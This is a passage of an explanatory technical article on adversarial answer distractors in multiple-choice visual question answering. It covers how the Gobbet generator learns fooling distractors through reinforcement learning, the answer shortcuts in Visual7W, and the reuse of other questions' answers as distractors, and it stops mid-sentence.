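# Adversarial answer distractors in multiple-choice visual question answering: how they fool models, and whether training on them restores robustness

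## What is a distractor attack on a multiple-choice visual question answering model?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. In the multiple-choice form, a model receives the image, the question and a short list of answer options, and has to pick the correct one. The wrong options are called distractors. The format is popular because grading only requires checking the chosen option against the key, whereas a correct free-form answer can be worded in many ways. But the difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends partly on its distractors. A distractor attack deliberately rewrites them to change how often a model answers correctly, while leaving the image and the question unchanged.

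*Good, Better, Best* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a distractor generator called Gobbet, gives a simple example. The question is "How many black cows are there?" and the correct answer is 3. A VQA model from 2016 picks 3 when the distractors are the original 9, 8 and 7, but picks "One" when they are replaced with "Two", "Four" and "One".

The correct count is still three, so the model may have failed because it never counted the cows in the first place. A rough sense of "a few cows" is enough to reject 7, 8 and 9, but not 1. Alternatively, the spelling may matter, since the correct answer is a digit and all three new options are words. We can't tell from a single item which explanation is right, but either way the original question tested less than it appeared to.

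### How a model picks an option

What a distractor can do depends on how the target model (the model under attack) turns a list of options into a choice.

Many older models score each option on its own. The model that fell for "One" is of this kind, and it comes from Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*. A pre-trained image network turns the picture into 2,048 numbers. Averaged word vectors turn the question into 300 numbers and the candidate answer into another 300. The model strings these together and passes them through a small neural network with one hidden layer:

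$$s(i,q,c) = \sigma\big(W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 [x_i; x_q; x_c]) + b\big)$$

Here $x_i$, $x_q$ and $x_c$ are the numbers that represent the image, the question and the candidate answer, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output estimates how likely the image-question-answer triple is to be correct. The network runs once per option, and the option with the highest score is chosen. The model in *Visual7W* (Zhu, Groth and colleagues, 2015) is a recurrent network that processes the image and then the question word by word, but it also computes a likelihood for each option and chooses the most likely one.

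Separate scoring has a useful consequence for an attacker: the score of the correct answer $a$ does not move when the distractors change. A set of distractors $D$ therefore fools the model exactly when (ignoring ties)

$$\max_{d \in D} s(i,q,d) > s(i,q,a).$$

One strong distractor is enough, and the others can be nonsense. Adding more options can only lower accuracy, never raise it.

Some models of the period fall in between. *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (Fukui, Park and colleagues, 2016) describes one that encodes each option with the same weights, merges the encoded options with a joint representation of the image and question, and projects the result to a vector with one entry per option.

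Current vision-language models (VLMs), large pre-trained models that take images and text and produce text, receive the image, the question and all the options in one prompt. The options are usually labelled with letters, and the model writes a letter or an answer. Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) test five such models on inputs of this kind in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. Because the options share a context, a distractor can also change how plausible the correct answer looks, so the inequality above no longer determines whether an attack succeeds. In principle, two distractors that are harmless alone could fool the model when they appear together.

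### What the attacker may change

Take an image $i$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $a$, all three fixed. A generator, meaning whatever program or model produces the distractors, outputs $k$ new wrong options $D = \{d_1, \dots, d_k\}$. The target model $f$ then chooses from $\{a\} \cup D$, and the attack succeeds on this item if

$$f(i, q, \{a\} \cup D) \in D, \quad \text{where every } d_j \text{ is a wrong answer to } q \text{ about } i.$$

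Lu and colleagues define essentially this task. They assume that the generator has only the correct answer to work from and no human-written distractors to imitate. The usual measure of an attack's effect over a whole test set is the drop from clean accuracy (on the original distractors) to attacked accuracy (on the same questions with generated distractors).

Most adversarial work on VQA changes something other than the distractors. A pixel attack changes the image slightly and leaves the text unchanged. *QAVA* (2025), for example, searches for an altered image that pushes a VLM's output far from the original output, with a penalty for distance from the original image. Such attacks can make models fail very simple questions. *PDA* (2026), a paper on defences, shows models misjudging the type of a soup, the colour of clothing or whether a scene is in daylight.

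Question attacks reword the text instead. In *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025), when "Is this room clean?" is changed to "Is this room neat?", the model still answers "yes" but now explains its answer with the irrelevant remark that there is a toilet and a sink. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (2025) changes both the image and the question. *MoGround* (2026) adds fabricated captions that describe the scene as if one particular wrong option were true. These captions also aim to lure the model to a wrong option, but they are not a distractor attack in the sense used here because they leave the options unchanged.

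(The word "distractor" also has a second meaning in this literature. For Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, distractors are irrelevant extra images, and in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) they are irrelevant visual or textual content in the input. Here a distractor is always a wrong answer option.)

### Why "still wrong" replaces "barely changed"

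Pixel attacks limit the size of the change so that the altered image stays almost identical to the original. The correct answer is then presumably the same, so a changed output is the model's mistake. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with a different photograph. Question attacks need a similar safeguard. The coordinated framework just mentioned penalises questions that are not fluent or that drift from the original meaning.

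A distractor attack doesn't need to limit how much a new option differs from the one it replaces. It can replace "9" with "One", for example. The attack leaves the image and question unchanged, so the correct answer stays correct, but a new option might also be correct. If the generator proposes "3 cows" as a distractor when that is also a correct answer, and the model picks it, the scoring program records an error that the model did not make. Each new option must therefore be a wrong answer to the question.

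The requirement that a distractor be wrong is harder to enforce than a limit on pixels. A computer can measure the distance between two images exactly, but deciding whether "Cloudy" is a wrong description of a particular sky takes judgement. Lu and colleagues use a language model to label two phrases as equivalent or not, and they penalise their generator whenever its distractor matches the correct answer in meaning. That should catch paraphrases, but the language model has no access to the image, so it cannot catch an option that means something different and is also true. In one of their examples, the question is what the sky looks like, the correct answer is "Stormy", and the generated distractors include "Cloudy" and "Clouds". The model picks "Cloudy" and the attack counts as a success, but a stormy sky is normally cloudy, so a human examiner might well accept the answer. An option that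 is marked wrong but is in fact correct, or at least defensible, is an invalid distractor.

This difficulty predates adversarial attacks. Zhu and colleagues used human-written distractors in their dataset because automatic methods tended to produce paraphrases of the correct answer.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, such as QAVA, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output. Gradients are better suited to altering pixels than answer options, because pixels can change by tiny amounts and answer options are made of whole words.

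An attacker with access only to scores can submit an option and see its plausibility score, but cannot see the model's internals. Lu and colleagues work in this setting and call it "semi white-box", though many other papers on adversarial examples would call it black-box. If the model scores options separately, the attacker can score a pool of 1,000 candidate answers in 1,000 queries and keep the three wrong answers with the highest scores. If the model reads its options jointly, that ranking is only a heuristic, because an option's score can depend on the others and the pool contains about 166 million possible sets of three.

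An attacker with no access to the target model can craft distractors against a substitute model and hope they transfer, meaning that they also fool a model that played no part in producing them. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), an image attack that builds its perturbations on a substitute image encoder, reports that a rival method does particularly well on the model BLIP-2, and attributes this to the rival having produced its images directly on BLIP-2 with full access. A strong result against the model that supplied the scores is therefore weak evidence of success against any other model.

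### Chance level and adversarial training

A model that guesses blindly among $k$ distractors and one correct answer is right $1/(k+1)$ of the time, or 25% with four options and 20% with five. Accuracy near this level means that the model does no better than guessing. Accuracy well below it means that the model systematically prefers the distractors, because a blind guesser would not be wrong that reliably. The baseline also matters when the number of options changes, since going from three distractors to four lowers even a blind guesser's accuracy by five percentage points.

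The standard countermeasure is adversarial training, which means training a model on examples built to fool it, usually mixed with ordinary ones. For distractor attacks, generated distractors replace some or all of the original ones in the training data, while the images, questions and correct answers stay the same. Retraining on this data can help only if the model learns from wrong answers. The model of Jabri and colleagues sees two incorrect triples for every correct one, with the wrong answers drawn from the question's own options, and learns to score them low. The recurrent model of Zhu and colleagues learns from correct answers alone, so new distractors would not affect its training. Where the method applies, it should be judged on both attacked accuracy, which should rise, and clean accuracy, which may fall.

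### Visual7W and its easy distractors

Lu and colleagues ran their attacks on Visual7W, which Zhu and colleagues released in 2015. The dataset has 47,300 images and 327,939 question-answer pairs, each with four options. Six of its seven question types have answers in words, while "which" questions have image regions as options. Fukui and colleagues note that the six types with worded answers make up 139,868 of the pairs, so a textual distractor attack can target less than half of the dataset.

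Crowd workers wrote the distractors. They saw the question and the correct answer, but not the image, and were told to write plausible answers with a different meaning. The test seemed demanding at first, since people scored 96.6% with the image and the best model scored 55.6%. But a recurrent network that received no image scored 46.2%, well above the 35.3% that people scored without the image. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to answer patterns the network had learned from the training set.

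A year later, Jabri and colleagues followed this up by training versions of their model without the image, the question or both. In *Being Negative but Constructively*, Chao, Hu and Sha (2017) repeated the experiment with a nearly identical model and also tested paid crowdworkers. The figures are accuracies in percent, and chance is 25.

| Available input | Model, Jabri and colleagues | Model, Chao and colleagues | People, Chao and colleagues |
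|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9 | 52.9 | not tested |
| Question and options | 58.5 | 58.2 | 36.4 |
| Image and options | 63.8 | 62.4 | 75.3 |
| Image, question and options | 67.1 | 65.7 | 88.4 |

(Human accuracy with everything available is lower here than the 96.6% above, at least in part because Chao and colleagues averaged individual workers, while Zhu and colleagues took the majority vote of five.)

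The model in the first row, given only the four answer choices, picks the right one more than half the time. With the image added but still no question, it reaches 63.8%, which beats the 62.2% that the model of Fukui and colleagues achieved with all the inputs. Adding the question raises accuracy by only 3.3 points. The image also adds little on "why" questions, where the full model gets 68% and a text-only version gets 64%. For example, the choices for why the ground is white are snow, sand, stones and concrete.

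These are shortcuts, regularities in the data that reveal the answer without the understanding the question is meant to test. Chao and colleagues traced two of them to the way the distractors were written. The first is statistical. If the wrong options were a fair sample of the phrases that serve as correct answers, each such phrase would appear as a distractor 10.7 times on average in the training set, but the actual average is 7.2. A phrase that often appears as a correct answer is therefore likely to be correct, and a rule that only compares how often each option was right and wrong in training scores 48.73% on the test questions. The second is visual. The people who wrote the distractors had not seen the picture, so many distractors name things that are not in it. For example, if the question is what animal is running and the options are dog, tiger, lion and cat, anyone looking at a photograph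 of a dog can choose the right answer without reading the question.

Jabri and colleagues also found that much of what their model learned was specific to one dataset. When they instead trained the version that received no questions on another benchmark, which uses photographs from the same collection but different answer options, its accuracy on Visual7W fell from 63.8% to 29.4%, close to guessing. They concluded that the VQA systems of the day did not perform significantly better than systems designed to exploit dataset biases.

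All of this concerns models from 2015 to 2017, which are now obsolete, but the questions in newer benchmarks have the same weakness. Across six more recent image and video benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that small vision-language models average 61.11% accuracy with all inputs and 51.57% when the question is removed.

A distractor attack can lower accuracy for two reasons. The new distractors may exploit a flaw in the target model, or they may lack the clues that made the old ones easy to rule out. In the second case, accuracy would drop even if nobody had optimised the distractors against any model.

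## How does a generator learn which wrong answers fool a model?

Gobbet, the generator in *Good, Better, Best*, learns by trial and error. It proposes a wrong answer, a trained VQA model scores how plausible that answer is, and Gobbet is trained to make high-scoring proposals more likely. Lu and colleagues published the final version of the paper at a CVPR workshop in 2022. In an earlier version, they called the method MLPR.

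Collections of hard distractors that a generator could learn to imitate rarely exist. In place of such examples, Lu and colleagues use scores from a trained VQA model, which can score any phrase. They reason that a model that has learned to recognise correct answers may also have learned which other answers would be plausible.

The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator trains against a second network that evaluates its output and improves alongside it. Lu and colleagues instead froze the second network, the VQA model, because they were concerned that training both at once might not converge. But freezing the model also preserves its flaws, so a generator that finds one can keep exploiting it throughout training.

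### Turning a score into a reward

Let $G_\theta(d \mid i,q)$ be the probability that the generator, with parameters $\theta$, proposes distractor $d$ for image $i$ and question $q$. Each proposal earns a reward $R(d)$, and the loss is the negative of the average reward:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{d \sim G_\theta}\,[R(d)]$$

Minimising this loss means proposing distractors that earn as much as possible. The reward rule has two cases:

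$$R(d) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } d \text{ is equivalent in meaning to the correct answer } a \\ J_\phi(i,q,d) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$J_\phi(i,q,d)$ is the score that the frozen VQA model gives to $d$ as an answer. The judgement of equivalence comes from BERT, a language model that Lu and colleagues use in a version trained on sentence similarity, and it is a plain yes or no. When the VQA model is the one by Jabri and colleagues, scores lie between 0 and 1. Every distractor that BERT lets through therefore earns something, while a paraphrase of the correct answer costs a full point. (The introduction of the paper describes the reward as the "negative judgment score", but the formula uses the score itself. Only the formula fits the aim, since a negated score would reward implausible answers.)

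The rule never compares the distractor's score with that of the correct answer, though this matters little when the target model scores options separately. It also rates distractors one at a time, so three near-copies earn as much as three different options. Finally, it does not check whether a distractor is the right kind of answer. If the answer to a counting question is "3", "shadows" passes the BERT check because it is not a paraphrase of "3", and it earns whatever score the VQA model gives it.

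Ordinary training would need to know how a small change in the distractor changes the reward. There is no such thing as a small change from one phrase to another, and the attacker in this setting cannot see inside the VQA model anyway. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, gets round both problems because it differentiates only the generator's own probabilities. Dropping $i$ and $q$ from the notation, the gradient of the average reward is

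$$\nabla_\theta \sum_d G_\theta(d)\,R(d) \;=\; \sum_d R(d)\,\nabla_\theta G_\theta(d) \;=\; \sum_d G_\theta(d)\,R(d)\,\nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(d)$$

The first step works because the reward of a given phrase does not depend on $\theta$, and the second uses the identity $\nabla G = G\,\nabla \log G$. The last sum is an average over the generator's own proposals, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{d \sim G_\theta}\,[R(d)\,\nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(d)]$$

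The training program estimates it by drawing some distractors from the generator, looking up their rewards and adding up the terms. Lu and colleagues draw several distractors for each question.

### What the generator is made of

Lu and colleagues first describe a generator that writes a distractor word by word. The VQA model can only score a finished phrase, so estimating the value of a half-written one would require completing it at random many times. The generator they actually built avoids this by choosing a whole phrase at once from a fixed pool.

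The pool holds 1,516 answers that pass a frequency threshold of 20. Lu and colleagues say it covers 2% of all choices in the training and validation data. Presumably they mean distinct choices, because Zhu and colleagues found that the 1,000 most frequent answers in Visual7W account for 63.5% of all answers.

The network itself is nearly the one by Jabri and colleagues, except that the answer has moved from the input to the output. In the earlier version of the paper the hidden layer has 4,096 units. The generator joins the averaged word vectors of the question and the features of the image into one vector $c$ and computes

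$$z = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 c + b_1) + b_2, \qquad G_\theta(d \mid i,q) = \mathrm{softmax}(z)_d$$

The vector $z$ has one entry per phrase in the pool, and softmax turns these entries into probabilities. The three most probable phrases become the distractors.

The correct answer affects the generator only through the penalty of −1 during training and is not one of its inputs. Lu and colleagues describe no filter that would remove the correct answer from the top three on a new question, so a generator that predicts answers well could include it among the distractors.

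A trained generator makes the attack faster. Scoring all 1,516 phrases for every question would find the best options in the pool against a target that scores each option separately, but Lu and colleagues do not report this search. The generator approximates its result in one pass, with no further queries to the target.

### One update by hand

In one published example, the question is "What sport are they playing?" and the correct answer is "Golf". Suppose the pool held only three phrases: "Playing golf", "Tennis" and "Daylight". The scores and probabilities here are invented. BERT flags "Playing golf" as equivalent to the correct answer, so its reward is −1. The VQA model gives "Tennis" a score of 0.3 and "Daylight" a score of 0.8. At the start, all three entries of $z$ are 0, so each phrase has a probability of one third.

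The gradient at $z$ has a simple form, which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give for caption generators trained with REINFORCE. If the generator draws phrase $d$, a training step of size $\eta$ changes entry $j$ by

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\, R(d)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[j=d] - p_j\big)$$

where $p_j$ is the current probability of phrase $j$, and $\mathbf{1}[j=d]$ is 1 for the phrase that the generator drew and 0 for the others. With $\eta = 1$, the three possible draws have these effects (the changes and probabilities are for "Playing golf", "Tennis" and "Daylight", in that order):

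| Phrase drawn | Reward | Change in $z$ | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Playing golf" | −1.0 | −0.67, +0.33, +0.33 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 |
| "Tennis" | 0.3 | −0.10, +0.20, −0.10 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 |
| "Daylight" | 0.8 | −0.27, −0.27, +0.53 | 0.24, 0.24, 0.53 |
| Average change over the three draws | | −0.34, +0.09, +0.26 | 0.23, 0.35, 0.42 |

The average update does what it should. "Daylight" gains most, "Playing golf" loses, and the expected reward rises from 0.03 to 0.21.

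A single draw can push the generator in the wrong direction, though. Any positive reward makes the drawn answer more likely, so if the generator happens to draw "Tennis", "Daylight" becomes less likely, even though it would have earned a higher reward. REINFORCE is known for this high variance, and the errors cancel out only over many draws.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. Rennie and colleagues use the reward of the model's own most likely output, so only draws with a higher reward become more probable. In the example, a baseline of 0.5 would change the reward for "Tennis" to −0.2 and make that answer less probable. Subtracting a number that does not depend on the draw leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to 0. Lu and colleagues include no baseline in their equations, but they acknowledge the variance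 and address it by giving the generator a better start.

The example also simplifies training by changing $z$ directly. Real training changes $W_1$, $b_1$, $W_2$ and $b_2$, which all questions share. If "Daylight" earns a high reward on questions about sports, cows and flags, training can raise the entry for "Daylight" in $b_2$, which contributes to $z$ regardless of the image and question. The generator can then end up giving the same answer to every question, and no term in the loss discourages this.

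### Two ways to start

Lu and colleagues trained two variants. Gobbet-base learns from rewards alone, while Gobbet-warmup first spends 80 epochs (passes through the training data) learning to predict the correct answer, then learns from rewards in the same way. In the earlier version, Lu and colleagues compare the second approach to an undercover police officer who fits in first and acts later.

A distractor generator can be trained on correct answers because a network that can predict the answer to a question about sports will put most of its probability on sports, and its second and third most probable answers make natural distractors. The penalty for paraphrases can then lower the score of the correct answer itself.

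The warmup also limits what the rewards can teach afterwards. Averaged over all draws, the change in an entry is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_j] = \eta\, p_j\,(R_j - \bar{R})$$

where $R_j$ is the reward of phrase $j$ and $\bar{R}$ is the current expected reward. A phrase with a tiny probability hardly moves, however much it would earn, because the generator almost never tries it. Take the same invented rewards, but let the warmed-up generator start with probabilities of 0.60 for "Playing golf", 0.39 for "Tennis" and 0.01 for "Daylight". The average changes are now −0.32, +0.30 and +0.01, and the new probabilities are 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01. "Tennis" has taken the lead, and "Daylight" is still at 1% even though it has the highest reward of the three.

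With enough further training, Gobbet-warmup could still settle on "Daylight", because both variants minimise the same loss. So the distractors it settles on probably depend partly on when training stops. Lu and colleagues set a maximum of 200 epochs and allow training to stop earlier.

### Which models fell for it

The experiments use three target models, all of which the previous section introduced without the short names that Lu and colleagues give them:

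- RevisitedVQA is the small network of Jabri and colleagues that scores each image-question-answer triple. It supplied the rewards for both variants.
- TellingVQA is the recurrent network of Zhu and colleagues, which learns from correct answers alone.
- MCB is the model of Fukui and colleagues, named after multimodal compact bilinear pooling. Fukui and colleagues wanted every number in the image representation to interact with every number in the question representation. Doing this directly would have taken 12.5 billion learned weights, so they compress the product to 16,000 numbers.

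TellingVQA and MCB played no part in training the generator, so their results measure transfer.

Lu and colleagues also ran three baselines. Q-type prior always uses the three most popular answers for that type of question. Adversarial Matching takes answers from other questions that fit the context but aren't too close to the correct answer. LSTM Q+I is a network that learned to predict the wrong answers trained VQA models had given, so it imitates past errors instead of learning from rewards. The figures are accuracies in percent, and chance is 25.

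| Distractors | TellingVQA | RevisitedVQA (reward source) | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| Q-type prior | 57.3 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| Adversarial Matching | 54.7 | 71.7 | 51.3 |
| LSTM Q+I | 41.7 | 68.9 | 85.7 |
| Gobbet-base | 86.5 | 0.01 | 26.5 |
| Gobbet-warmup | 33.7 | 49.1 | 37.5 |

(There are two small puzzles in these numbers. Lu and colleagues give RevisitedVQA's clean accuracy as 64.8% in their table and 65.8% in their text. And MCB scores exactly 85.7% on two quite different sets of distractors, which they do not comment on.)

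Gobbet-warmup is the only method that lowers the accuracy of all three models by a wide margin. Accuracy drops by 21.9 points for TellingVQA, about 16 for RevisitedVQA and 24.7 for MCB, but none of the three falls below chance.

Gobbet-base's effect varies far more from model to model. RevisitedVQA's accuracy falls to 0.01%, which would be about four correct answers on the standard test set of 42,031 questions, where random guessing would get more than 10,000. MCB's accuracy falls roughly to chance. But TellingVQA scores 30.9 points higher than it does on human-written distractors, and higher than it does on any baseline's.

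The baselines do badly overall. All three raise RevisitedVQA's accuracy, and two of them raise MCB's by a lot. LSTM Q+I lowers TellingVQA's accuracy by 13.9 points, so imitating the errors of VQA models can work, but the effect did not carry over to the other two models. Q-type prior fails even though its options are popular correct answers, so popularity alone does not make a distractor hard.

### "Shadows" and "Daylight"

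The following table gives four of the five published examples, which show what the two variants had learned. The distractor that RevisitedVQA picked, according to the marks in the earlier version, is in bold. Where nothing is bold, it picked the correct answer.

| Question and correct answer | Original distractors | Gobbet-base | Gobbet-warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many black cows are there? 3 | 9, 8, 7 | **Shadows**, During daylight, In the daytime | Two, Four, **One** |
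| What sport are they playing? Golf | **Baseball**, Hockey, Basketball | Shadows, **During daylight**, Daylight | **Baseball**, Soccer, Tennis |
| Why is there a piece missing? Someone ate some | It was removed, **It was put somewhere else**, Someone took it | Shadows, **Daylight**, During daylight | **To eat**, To cook, For display |
| What two colors are in the flag directly above the cats head? Green and yellow | **Blue and white**, Black and red, Green and black | **Shadows**, Daylight, In the daytime | Blue, Legs, Orange |

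Gobbet-base produces nearly the same distractors every time. Its fifteen distractors in the five published examples consist of only five phrases, all about shadows or daylight. The generator has in effect stopped using the image and the question. It hardly needs them, because these phrases fool RevisitedVQA on nearly every question in the test set.

When the question is how many cows are in a picture, RevisitedVQA gives "Shadows" a higher score than "3". This is a real defect in the model, and the attack that reveals it is fair because "Shadows" is certainly a wrong answer. Distractors like this would be worthless in a school test, since nobody who can see the picture would choose them.

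In the earlier version, Lu and colleagues attribute the defect to an "overly biased objective function" without explaining further. The way RevisitedVQA is trained suggests a more specific explanation. The only wrong answers in its training are each question's own distractors. For a counting question these are numbers, so the model rarely if ever learns that "Daylight" is a bad answer to "How many?". Its training does include daytime phrases as answers to "when" questions, and they seem to be correct there very often, because the version that Jabri and colleagues trained on the options alone got 74.3% of those questions right. A model can learn from such data that daytime phrases are good answers in general, and nothing in its training would correct this.

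Hu, Chao and Sha (2018), in *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering*, provide some independent support. They trained a scorer in the same way and reached 65.7% on Visual7W, but only 30.2% on a second multiple-choice dataset, where each question has seven options. They argue that this training teaches the scorer to separate the correct answer from a few wrong ones, but not from all the other possible answers. When they retrained the scorer to pick the correct answer out of a much larger set, which included hundreds of answers sampled from other questions, its accuracy on the second dataset rose to 48.4%. This experiment tested transfer between datasets and did not include distractors like Gobbet's. But a scorer trained this way would have been given "Daylight" as a wrong answer to questions of every kind, so the same trick would probably work less well on it.

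The explanation is weaker for "Shadows", because there is no comparable evidence that it is usually correct when it appears. This is possible, though, given the imbalance Chao and colleagues found between correct answers and distractors in Visual7W.

The three options resemble each other because of how RevisitedVQA represents answers. It averages word vectors, which gives similar phrases similar representations. Jabri and colleagues point out that "two people" and "two persons" therefore get similar scores. If "Daylight" scores high, "During daylight" will too. Since the reward gives no credit for variety, near-copies fill the top three places.

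### Why TellingVQA got better

TellingVQA does not share the defect, because it learned which words follow a given image and question. In the training data, a number almost always follows "How many black cows are there?" "Shadows" is a very unlikely continuation, so TellingVQA can reject all three of Gobbet-base's options on the wording of the question alone.

MCB also fits the pattern. According to Lu and colleagues, it trains on both correct and wrong options, as RevisitedVQA does, so its training may have the same gap. The off-topic phrases fooled these two models, which learned to separate correct answers from human-written distractors, but not the third, which learned only from correct answers. Three models are too few to settle the matter. MCB also complicates the pattern, because it scores 85.7% against the three most popular answers per question type and so can easily reject some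 ill-fitting options.

Lu and colleagues describe Gobbet-base as overfitted to its reward source, which seems right. A low loss does not guarantee good distractors, and warmup helps because it keeps the generator from fully optimising a flawed reward. Their further claim that warmup keeps the generator out of a "biased local minima trap" is harder to accept. A local minimum is a place where training gets stuck with a worse loss than it could have reached, but Gobbet-base almost certainly has a lower loss than the generator with warmup, since it is rewarded for high scores from RevisitedVQA and its options outscore the correct answer nearly every time.

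Lu and colleagues mention another possible remedy, combining the scores of several VQA models into one reward. "Daylight" would have to look plausible to TellingVQA as well. They report no experiment with this approach.

### What the warmed-up generator learned

Gobbet-warmup generates numbers when the question asks for a number and sports when it asks for a sport. The generator never receives the correct answer, so it cannot select concepts for their similarity to that answer, although Lu and colleagues describe the process as replacing the correct answer with similar concepts. When the correct answer is "Golf", it generates baseball, soccer and tennis because the question contains the words "What sport", and presumably also because the picture shows people outdoors on grass.

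An average of word vectors is a crude summary of a sentence, as the flag question shows. The question asks for two colours, but the generator offers "Blue", "Orange" and "Legs". The average seems to have lost the "two", and the cat's head may have led the generator to another body part. RevisitedVQA failed this question with the original distractors but answers it correctly with the generated ones.

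The four examples show no net effect on accuracy. RevisitedVQA gets only the cow question right with the original distractors, and only the flag question right with those from Gobbet-warmup. It picks "Baseball" over "Golf" in both versions of the sports question, because "Baseball" was already among the human-written options. The examples show what kind of options the generator produces, but not how often those options fool a model. The attack table is much better evidence that the distractors are harder.

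Lu and colleagues do not report what happens if training stops after the 80 epochs on correct answers, before any rewards. Such a generator would probably also offer a sport when the correct answer is a sport and a number when it is a number, and its distractors might already be hard for all three models. There is a hint of this in the table, where Gobbet-warmup hurts TellingVQA and MCB more than it hurts RevisitedVQA, the only model whose scores it received. If the rewards accounted for most of the difficulty, one would expect RevisitedVQA to be hurt most, as it was by Gobbet-base. The results therefore show that the two stages together produce harder distractors, but not how much the feedback from the target model contributed.

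### Other ways to learn from wrong choices

More recent work on text-only questions also uses answerers' mistakes to train generators, but with different methods. In *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025), the generator is a language model and the answerers are students. Unlike Gobbet, this generator receives the correct answer as input. It also first determines whether the distractors should be true or false statements, because a question such as "Select the incorrect statement" needs true ones.

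Its training has two stages, similar to Gobbet-warmup's. The model first learns to reproduce existing distractors from a dataset of student choices. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation instead of REINFORCE. This method trains on pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred distractors are those more likely to challenge students, so training would not favour a phrase like "Daylight" unless students chose it. This requires collecting students' answers, the kind of data that Lu and colleagues set out to do without.

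*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) again uses a model to judge distractors. Gobbet's reward is a plausibility score, but this paper measures a distractor's strength by estimating how strongly it attracts a model over repeated attempts at the question. To train language models, the paper reduces questions from MMLU-Pro, a text-only benchmark, to two options and varies the strength of the one distractor. The distractors that worked best were chosen using the model being trained as the judge.

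## Can answers borrowed from other questions serve as hard distractors?

Every VQA dataset holds thousands of phrases that people wrote as correct answers. Reusing them as distractors for other questions requires no trained generator or access to a target model. It can also remove one of the shortcuts in Visual7W, where phrases that are often correct appear too rarely as distractors.

Most borrowed answers would be useless as distractors, though. "In the daytime" answers many questions, but it is obviously wrong when the question asks for the colour of a bus. It is hard to find an answer that suits both the new question and the new image but is still wrong.

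### Similar questions and shared images

Chao and colleagues borrowed two kinds of distractors from other questions. The first kind are the correct answers to similar questions, which their program finds by averaging the word vectors in each question and comparing the averages. A model that ignores the image can't easily rule these out, because they answer nearly the same question. The second kind are the correct answers to other questions about the same image. These fit the picture, so a model that ignores the question can't easily rule them out.

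Ideally, each distractor would fit both the question and the picture, but that is rarely possible. If the question is what vehicle a photograph shows and the only vehicle is a train, only the correct answer fits both. Chao and colleagues therefore gave each question three distractors that fit the question and three that fit the picture. With the correct answer, that makes seven options, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 14.3%.

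They then repeated their missing-input experiment on Visual7W. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Available input | Human-written distractors | Same image | Similar questions | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 17.7 |
| Image and options | 62.4 | 27.3 | 55.0 | 23.6 |
| Question and options | 58.2 | 84.1 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Image, question and options | 65.7 | 84.1 | 57.6 | 52.0 |
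| People, with everything | 88.4 | not tested | not tested | 84.1 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |

Distractors borrowed from other questions about the same image are very easy when used alone. The model gets 84.1% from the question and options, and adding the image doesn't help. For example, if the question is what colour an umbrella is and the wrong options are a man, a bus stop and rain, the right answer is the only colour.

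A model given all the inputs scores 8.1 points lower with distractors borrowed from similar questions than with human-written ones. But a model that isn't given the question still gets 55.0%, presumably because many of the borrowed answers name things that aren't in the picture.

With both kinds of distractor together, the model needs both the question and the image. The question now adds 28.4 points to the model's score with the image and options alone, up from 3.3. The image adds 14.2 points, up from 7.5.

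Chao and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of distractor and tested it on the same kind. The lower accuracy therefore shows that the questions became harder, not that a model trained on human-written distractors would fall for the new ones. Some of the drop from 65.7% to 52.0% comes from having seven options instead of four.

Another of their experiments separates how common a distractor is from how plausible it is. They added six random answers to the three human-written distractors, choosing each answer with probability proportional to how often it is correct. A model that received only the options then scored 11.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance, so the options alone gave almost no clue to the correct answer. The full model still scored 60.2%, but it scored 45.1% when same-image and similar-question distractors replaced the six random answers.

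Borrowed answers can also be correct by accident. The program deletes candidates that contain the correct answer or form part of it. It then measures each remaining candidate's similarity to the correct answer in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, and rejects those that score 0.9 or more. "Lady" and "woman" score 0.632, while "cat" and "dog" score 0.857. Any threshold low enough to reject "lady" as a distractor for "woman" would therefore also reject "dog" as a distractor for "cat", and a threshold of 0.9 accepts both. Same-image distractors may also be correct when a question has more than one true answer. If it asks what is in the background, for example, both "sky" and "mountains" may be true.

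People score 4.3 points lower on the new options than on the old ones. Chao and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of options, which is plausible, but invalid distractors would have the same effect.

### Adversarial Matching

A year later, *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) treated borrowing as an optimisation problem. Its dataset, Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), has 290,000 questions about 110,000 movie scenes. A typical question is why one person is pointing at another. Crowd workers wrote the questions, the correct answers and a rationale for each answer, but no distractors. A model must choose the right answer from four options, and then the right rationale from another four.

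The distractors come from a method called Adversarial Matching, which Lu and colleagues later used as a baseline for Gobbet, with mixed results. It gives every pairing of a question $q_i$ with another question's correct answer $a_j$ a weight:
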